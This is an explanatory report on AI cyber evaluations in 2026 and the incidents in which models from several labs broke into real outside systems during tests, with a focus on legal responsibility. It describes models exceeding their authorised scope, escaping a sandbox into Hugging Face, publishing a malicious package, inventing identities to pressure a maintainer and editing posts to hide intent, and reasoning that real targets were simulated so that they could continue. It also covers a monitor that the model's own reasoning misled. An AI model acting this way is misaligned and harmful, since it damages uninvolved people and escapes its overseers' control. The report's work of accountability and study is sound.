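# The regulatory gap for AI models that attack outside systems during testing

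## What are AI hacking tests, and who takes part in them?

An AI hacking test, which the industry calls a cyber evaluation, measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google), run these tests before they release a model. They often bring in evaluators, outside organisations that build or run the tests. The target is normally an invented company on a simulated network, but in July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Commentators soon argued that no existing legal framework covers an AI model that attacks someone during a test, and asked who is responsible for the damage. Both issues depend on who controlled each part of the test and who had agreed to it.

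### Why labs measure hacking ability

A model can use the same skills to find a flaw in a program so that its owner can fix it, or to exploit that flaw. A lab cannot tell how far those skills go without testing the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing before release, and adds that the results help the company design safeguards, the filters and monitoring that block harmful use once the public has access. The evaluator Irregular, whose test networks featured in several of the 2026 cases, scores a model's hacking and then recommends safeguards, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

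The tests have had to get harder quickly. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to puzzles from hacking competitions, then to single tasks such as disabling a firewall, and now to scenarios in which the model has to chain many such tasks, as a real intruder would. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 competition-style puzzles. By May 2026, a version of its Claude Mythos Preview model could complete both of the cyber ranges (simulated networks) that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was using to test models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the institute's figures of six successes in ten attempts on one range and three in ten on the other, which no model had completed before.

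Evaluators fill their simulated networks with lifelike detail, which improves the measurement. But it also means a model that encounters a realistic-looking company has no particular reason to conclude that the company is real.

### From prompt to flag

Most of the 2026 cases began as capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to Irregular's description of its testing platform, the model receives a prompt with a goal, some details of the environment and instructions for using tools, typically a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. The model writes a command, the shell runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. This continues until the model finds the flag or reaches its interaction limit.

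The flag is usually an unguessable random string of characters in a file or in a machine's memory. A run counts as a success if the string appears in a command, in the output or in the model's answer, so no expert has to judge it. This scoring ignores how the model got the flag, and the prompt generally doesn't specify a method either. However, Frenkel reports that Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries.

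Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario at length because it later went wrong. Irregular wanted to know whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm access sensitive data in a live production database. The model had to survey the firm's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the firm and gave the model that name and the target's internal addresses.

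Evaluators run these tests in large numbers. Irregular says that testing before a release takes at least thousands of simulations, spread over the new model, an older one for comparison and often others, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A single run can also take many hours. In an assessment of its models' behaviour published in September 2026, Anthropic examined seven runs that had gone astray, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No human team follows this many runs as they happen. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

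According to the same post, cyber tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. When a target is offline or a task has no solution, the model tends to look for another way to finish. Evaluators repeat these tests many thousands of times, so even a very rare kind of misstep will eventually occur.

### Why the safeguards come off

A released model usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block requests such as writing malware. If the evaluator left them on, a low score might mean only that the classifiers blocked the requests, and it would reveal little about what an attacker could do after getting past them. SecureBio, another evaluator, asks labs for versions without safety filters or safety training for this reason. OpenAI (2026) also says that some tests lower the safeguards "to measure underlying capability".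 The practice is ordinary enough that NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance for third-party evaluators, includes "capability elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do, as a step in its best-practice guide.

Labs can remove more or fewer of a model's safeguards for testing. In the tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models ran without classifiers and without the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training, which is meant to make a model decline harmful acts. That training offered little protection in these tests, because each test consists of an instruction to attack something. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack safety training.

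Anthropic writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Evaluators usually contain the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. In practice, one connection has to stay open, because the model runs on the lab's servers while its commands run inside the sandbox, and the two must exchange text. In its August guidance, Anthropic allows only that connection and tells evaluators to keep the access keys for it outside the sandbox and to verify the whole setup before every evaluation.

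A misconfiguration, meaning a mistake in the set-up, can undo all of this without anyone noticing. The result is a containment failure, in which the model acts on systems outside the test, whether it broke out or someone had left access open. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Ordinary security alarms add little protection, because a model in a hacking test routinely sets them off by doing what the evaluator asked. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of turns.

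Some evaluators deliberately give models internet access during tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gave models live access, with the classifiers off, because a capable human attacker would have the internet too. Irregular makes the same argument and calls controlled access "at times critical" for a realistic test. The argument is fair, but without a technical barrier around the test environment, other people's safety depends on what the evaluator has told the model to leave alone and on the model's willingness to comply. OpenAI describes the limit in one UK AISI test as an "intended authorization boundary", which allowed the models to attack only certain simulated networks. The prompt listed those networks and named several systems as off limits, but UK AISI had not told the models how they could and could not use the internet.

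### Lab, evaluator and outside firm

Anthropic says it hires evaluators because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and because they provide an independent assessment. The first reason is easy to believe, since Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house and keeps them private so that a model cannot have memorised the solutions during training. The second needs some qualification because Irregular refers to the labs as its customers. Irregular is also small for the role it plays. Frenkel describes a Tel Aviv start-up, founded in 2023, with roughly 45 employees and about $80 million in venture capital, that works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Public bodies such as UK AISI provide another kind of check. In August 2026 the US government finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, though The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking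 powers* reported that officials had yet to settle how they would disclose the results.

In a test like Irregular's, the lab controls the model. It trained the model, picks which version to test (sometimes an unreleased internal model), and decides whether the safeguards stay on. The evaluator invents the target and controls the network, including any route to the internet.

Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts leave it unclear which company should have written limits on targets into the prompt. Anthropic refers to "our evaluation prompt", in which it told Claude that there was no internet access, and says the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions in its scenario included the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because naming a target does not rule out attacking anything else. Responsibility for monitoring the runs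 also overlapped, and Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Other tests divide the work differently. As a trusted partner, UK AISI can switch off a lab's classifiers itself, and it ran its test on its own machines. A lab that tests a model in-house fills both roles.

The third party is the outside firm, an organisation that has no part in the test but whose systems the model reaches. It has no control over the test, including the choice of model and network, and does not know that one is going on. Its only protection is its own defences, which were poor in Anthropic's cases. The models got in through weak passwords and through pages that asked for no login. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) points out that the firms did not discover the break-ins themselves but learned of them when a lab called.

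### Permission, and four legal terms

Companies have paid people to hack them for decades. In an ordinary penetration test, the owner of a system hires security specialists to attack it and report what they find. Before the work starts, the two sides agree in writing on which systems the testers may attack, on which dates, with what techniques, and whom to call if something breaks. A careful tester also checks that the client owns the listed addresses, since a client cannot authorise attacks on someone else's systems. Without the written agreement, much of the work would be computer crime. Some companies also publish a standing invitation for strangers to look for flaws in their systems, under terms the company sets.

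An AI hacking test starts with equally clear permission, because the evaluator owns the simulated network or has the right to use it, and can let a model do anything there. That permission covers only the simulated network. However the prompt was worded, neither Irregular nor Anthropic could authorize a model to enter the database of a company that had never heard of either of them. A human tester who mistypes an address and breaks into the wrong company also lacks permission, but the tester's client had at least asked for an attack on its own systems. In the AI case, no owner of a live system had asked for an attack.

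Four legal terms come up repeatedly in arguments over such cases. Their exact meanings vary between countries and statutes, but the core meaning of each is fairly stable.

- **Authorisation** is permission to enter a computer system, or to do a particular thing there, from someone with the power to give it.
- **Intent** means acting in order to bring about a result, and many legal systems extend it to acting in the knowledge that the result is practically certain.
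- **Recklessness** means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway.
- **Negligence** means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, whether or not one noticed the danger.

Suppose an engineer starts a hacking test on a network with an open route to the internet. The engineer acted with intent if they opened the route so that the model would attack a rival company. They were reckless if they suspected the route was open but went ahead because the deadline was close, and negligent if they never checked when a careful engineer would have. Lawyers call intent and recklessness mental elements, meaning states of mind that a law requires before it holds someone guilty or liable. Negligence depends on whether conduct met a standard, so a claimant need not show what the engineer was thinking.

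Labs have begun to use some of these words about the models themselves. Anthropic's September assessment lists "recklessness" among the faults of its Claude models, and calls the way Claude Mythos 5 judged its situation "negligent". Anthropic is describing patterns in the models' behaviour, whereas the law applies these terms to people and companies, not to models.

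## What happened when Irregular's test networks were open to the internet?

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the real internet from hacking tests that Irregular had built, and broke into the systems of outside firms. Irregular now describes the incidents as one issue, but the labs disclosed them separately over seven weeks and gave different accounts of what went wrong.

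Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, took part in the security testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The next month, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by a team from the company that included Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, set out best practices for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The company has offices in Israel and the US, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Many large labs relied on this small company, so a fault in its networks could reach all of them.

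### How the fault came to light

Anthropic found the open connection only because a separate case at OpenAI prompted it to look. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic stopped all of its own hacking tests and began searching their transcripts, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three outside firms, but it could not yet reach the third.

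Irregular then warned its other customers, including OpenAI on 29 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed it had told all the relevant developers in late July.

Anthropic's first search of the transcripts was incomplete because the AI agent running it missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the much wider search that followed. A filter checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and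 nothing else as severe.

That is fairly reassuring, but an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning of the model it is checking. In a separate experiment, Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the worst of the four transcripts, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them. The wide search did catch this incident, but it may have missed others for the same reason.

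The model in the January incident got out by the same route that another Claude model used months later. The opening had therefore remained through a long stretch of testing without either company noticing it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its task was to break into the chat application of an invented company and find the name of one user. After some 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company. The name Irregular had chosen for the company nearly matched a real firm's. The real firm's website was reachable, and the model attacked it in four separate runs.

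In July Anthropic reported that these runs had extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, the model in the most aggressive run downloaded the email addresses of all the users, read private chat histories and deleted a user's account. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. This fits Irregular's statement that models belonging to "a few" of its customers targeted the same domain. Models from more than one lab seem to have repeatedly broken into the same small firm, which had weak security.

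In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the test telling the invented company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account there, and thought it needed a phone number to get an address. It tried payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's automatic scanner, which leaked its credentials to the model, and the model used them to enter the company's database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. If so,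 the damage was smaller than 15 compromised systems would usually mean, but only by luck. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another malicious package.

The third model was an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the task. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one outside firm, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control tool. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

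In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because of a set-up error in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried seven more times, then explored, got into an outside party's machine and gained administrator access. It changed settings there and read one person's personal information before it used up its token budget. Anthropic considers this incident no more severe than the others, partly because the model tried to quit. Anthropic's share of the blame is easiest to see in this incident, because a working quit command would probably have ended the run.

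The outside firms remain anonymous. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI published its account on 4 August. In one capture-the-flag test, the invented target again shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond that site's own data, but its audit was unfinished. OpenAI did not name the model or give the date of the test.

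Meta's case became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August. It did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), although the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the name as part of Meta's disclosure in a letter. Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), refers only to "a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta promised a full post-mortem once it had all the facts, according to *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 界面 (Jiemian).

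Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. It had said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had found public information online, guessed credentials for websites it took to be part of the test, and stopped in all three instances. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*, mentions password guessing in only one of the three. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model retrieved no information.

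Google said it kept quiet because the episode was a case of "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. That may be a sensible test for whether AI researchers need to hear about an incident, but it is irrelevant to whether the three companies or their users needed to know.

| Lab and model | Date of test | Date of discovery | Outside firms told | Made public | Known harm |
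|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Undisclosed date, by 9 September | 9 September | Administrator access to one party's system; settings changed; one person's data read |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed; April or later | 23–24 July | 27 July* | 30 July | Credentials and user data taken; chat histories read; a user account deleted |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Undisclosed; April or later | 23–24 July | 27 July* | 30 July | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; one security company's database entered |
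| Anthropic, internal research model | Undisclosed; April or later | 23–24 July | 27 July* | 30 July | One firm entered; files downloaded; remote-control tool installed |
| OpenAI, model undisclosed | Undisclosed | 29 July, from Irregular | Undisclosed date, by 4 August | 4 August | One website exploited and operated with found credentials |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (named by the press) | Undisclosed | Late July, from Irregular | Undisclosed date | 5 August | One firm breached; internal systems changed, according to Mann |
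| Google, Gemini (version undisclosed) | May 2026 | Late July, from Irregular | Undisclosed date | 18 September | Three companies' systems entered; reportedly no data taken |

*Anthropic had not managed to reach one of these three firms by 30 July. It had notified all of them by 9 September.

The table cannot be used to count the victims, because some rows probably describe the same firm. Constantin places all the incidents in May and in the same tests. That cannot be right for Anthropic's incidents, because one happened in January and Anthropic says the earliest of the other three dates to April.

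### What the models were told, and how they behaved

All four of Anthropic's prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems were in scope. OpenAI's models received the same false information about internet access. A model that believed this had some reason to treat any system it could reach as part of the test environment. In July, Anthropic relied on this explanation when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure.

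Anthropic revised its view in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

Much of the evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers reran a model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what it had just seen, and counted how often it behaved differently. They also stopped the transcripts at various points and questioned the model. The models differed considerably.

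**Mythos 5** wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the clock on its machines showed 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real. Stronger hints made it much more likely to write that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the reruns.

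**Opus 4.7**, by contrast, recognised that the website and its users were real, and assumed that a real company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it said every time that it had none. A notice on the target's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a blunt note from the operator cut it to zero.

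The internal model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It eventually decided to stop, which in July seemed the most hopeful part of the incident, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. But when researchers reran the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

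**The early Opus 4.6** never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only about 1% of its reasoning. Anthropic has examined this transcript less closely than the other three.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. The edited transcripts are imperfect copies of the original situation, AI graders scored most of the answers, and a model partway through an attack may continue simply because it has already started. The experiments still help show which precautions might have worked. Anthropic had suggested in July that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The results for Opus 4.7 support that, but those for Mythos 5 are less reassuring. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it came immediately before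 the action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The transcript in question contained almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the top might have lost its effect long before it was needed.

The labs are also responsible for how they trained the models, which no change to Irregular's network would have fixed. Anthropic had prepared two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic chose the version without those exercises because staff found it more pleasant to use and its safety scores were only slightly lower. It now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

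The problem has not gone away. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably inflated, because the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought that none of it was real.

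Google's judgement of Gemini seems generous in comparison. Adkins said that "the model acted appropriately" because it stopped once it identified its target as a real company, but it had already guessed its way in. Anthropic's internal model also stopped on its own, but Anthropic wrote that the model had gone further than the company would want.

### Misunderstanding, misconfiguration or escape?

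Anthropic describes the open connection as a joint failure, caused by "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI mentions a misconfiguration in the testing environment but doesn't say who was responsible. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) also reports a misconfiguration by the testing partner in Google's case.

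The choice of word affects who looks careless. If Irregular was supposed to seal the network and forgot, the fault is mostly Irregular's. But if Irregular sometimes provided internet access on purpose and a lab assumed it had not, both should have checked. The published accounts don't make clear which happened. Anthropic uses both words and says neither company knew about the open connection. Irregular writes that access was "unintentionally made available", but also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings". That promise suggests the two sides had never properly written down what the network was supposed to allow.

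Irregular's spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin points out that this fits poorly with the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. Irregular is mostly right that there was no escape. Unlike OpenAI's models, which defeated a working barrier on their way to Hugging Face, these models did not have to. But some of them did more than use an open connection. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task, and the internal model got there by routing its traffic through the machines it was attacking. A test that checked only whether the model's own machine could load a web page might have missed both routes.

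Outside specialists had little sympathy. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access is a matter of "basic control measures".

### What Irregular and METR have said since

On 7 August Martin reported asking Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. The spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson called the three labs' incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faults in the network or undisclosed break-ins.

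Google's confirmation six weeks later makes that answer look worse. If Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July, as it later confirmed, it already knew about Gemini when it declined to answer. A decent defence is that a contractor should let its customers make their own announcements, and Irregular has said it timed its statements out of respect for their processes. But this arrangement let the company with the most reason to wait decide when to inform the public.

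Irregular's longest statement, an undated post that was online by mid-August, has a similar problem. Irregular writes that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented by then. Irregular also traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the unlucky company name. Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and that the fourth came from another challenge on the same system. If Anthropic is right, a better name would have prevented only one of its four incidents, and the underlying fault lay in infrastructure that many tests shared.

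Irregular also argues that the affair reveals little about any particular model, because the domain was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. That is a fair point about skill, but Anthropic's experiments tested whether a model that can break in will hold back, and the models clearly differed in that respect.

An independent account may still come from METR. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period in question, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. On 16 October Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees. A METR review that appeared four days later concerned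 a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from that report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December, so public knowledge of them still comes almost entirely from the companies involved.

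## How did the other AI intrusions of 2026 differ?

Irregular's test networks were open to the internet by mistake. The other intrusions in the legal debate happened differently. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed sandbox and then into Hugging Face. UK AISI gave its models internet access on purpose. The agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that attacked RubyGems and an Australian government website seem to have been doing ordinary research, not hacking tests.

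### OpenAI's own test and Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) bases its case for better reporting laws on the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because the models "imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party" before OpenAI had finished testing them. OpenAI ran the test on its own research systems, without an outside evaluator. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag.

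According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced safeguards in an environment without direct internet access. On 8 July the agents got past the containment and reached the internet.

The next day an agent took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 11 July agents were executing commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first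 statement to add that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Most of them already had the correct flag, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of intrusion did not improve their scores. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal.

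Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Its statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true, but it gives OpenAI too much credit, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before the alert. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

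OpenAI's first statement also described the test environment as "highly isolated", but the August account makes that hard to accept. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff repaired the service and let hacking tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

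This affects how much blame OpenAI deserves. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. That was reasonable given what was public then. By the end of August, it was clear that agents had already escaped similar environments and that some people at OpenAI knew.

### UK AISI's test with the internet switched on

UK AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 separate events, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 17 were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the count overstates how widespread the behaviour was.

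In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had sent. The maintainer rejected the code. One member of the public opened a malicious file, but used an isolated machine because they suspected what it was.

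GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. It reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and briefly put a server carrying attack code on the public internet. OpenAI says the server's set-up did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. Nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran, so the alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

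UK AISI's agents already had open internet access, so they did not have to break out of a test environment. UK AISI had judged this access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task harder and led the agent to believe that it could not solve it without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt only partly explains their behaviour.

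### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

RubyGems is the public library from which Ruby programmers install code. In May, a flood of junk and malicious packages forced its maintainers to suspend new accounts for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). The public did not know who was behind it until September, when the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published a report blaming OpenAI's agents.

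The evidence that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes that many packages had "oai" in their name or author details and that the code looked machine-written. He is most persuaded by the files the packages were fetching, which resembled those sought by agents that had misused abandoned wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

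Many of the packages abused RubyDoc, a documentation site, to collect public documents from British government websites, which suggests that someone had given the agents a research task. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that there were more than 2,000 packages and that the agents were able to run code on RubyDoc's servers. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, but it is not clear whether they succeeded. Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the tasks benign. RubyGems still had to turn new users away. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had meant these agents to have internet access.

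The facts of the Australian case are firmer. On 19 June, OpenAI researchers had an agent search online for information about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

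The slow notification was worse than the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. Two weeks later the company published its long account of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

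Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable". He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised within the week and promised an Australian task force.

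On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the findings private. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which generally makes a company guilty when someone acting for it commits a crime it had not taken proper steps to prevent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". None of this is law yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date.

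### Who controlled the barrier that failed?

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AISI cases in early August. It warned against treating them as one escalating story and argued that each was a different kind of failure with "a different liability profile". That seems right, but the firm had to sort the cases by the causes the organisations had disclosed by then, and OpenAI's account changed considerably three weeks later. It is more reliable to compare the cases by who controlled the barrier that failed, because that depends less on how each organisation describes its own mistake.

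| Case | Who ran the work | Way to the internet | Who controlled the failed barrier | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Apparently OpenAI | RubyGems, RubyDoc and people trying to register |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Open by design | OpenAI | Services Australia |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Closed, but agents broke out | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, owners of four accounts elsewhere |
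| UK AISI, July | UK AISI | Open by design | UK AISI | GitHub and open-source maintainers; no lasting harm found |
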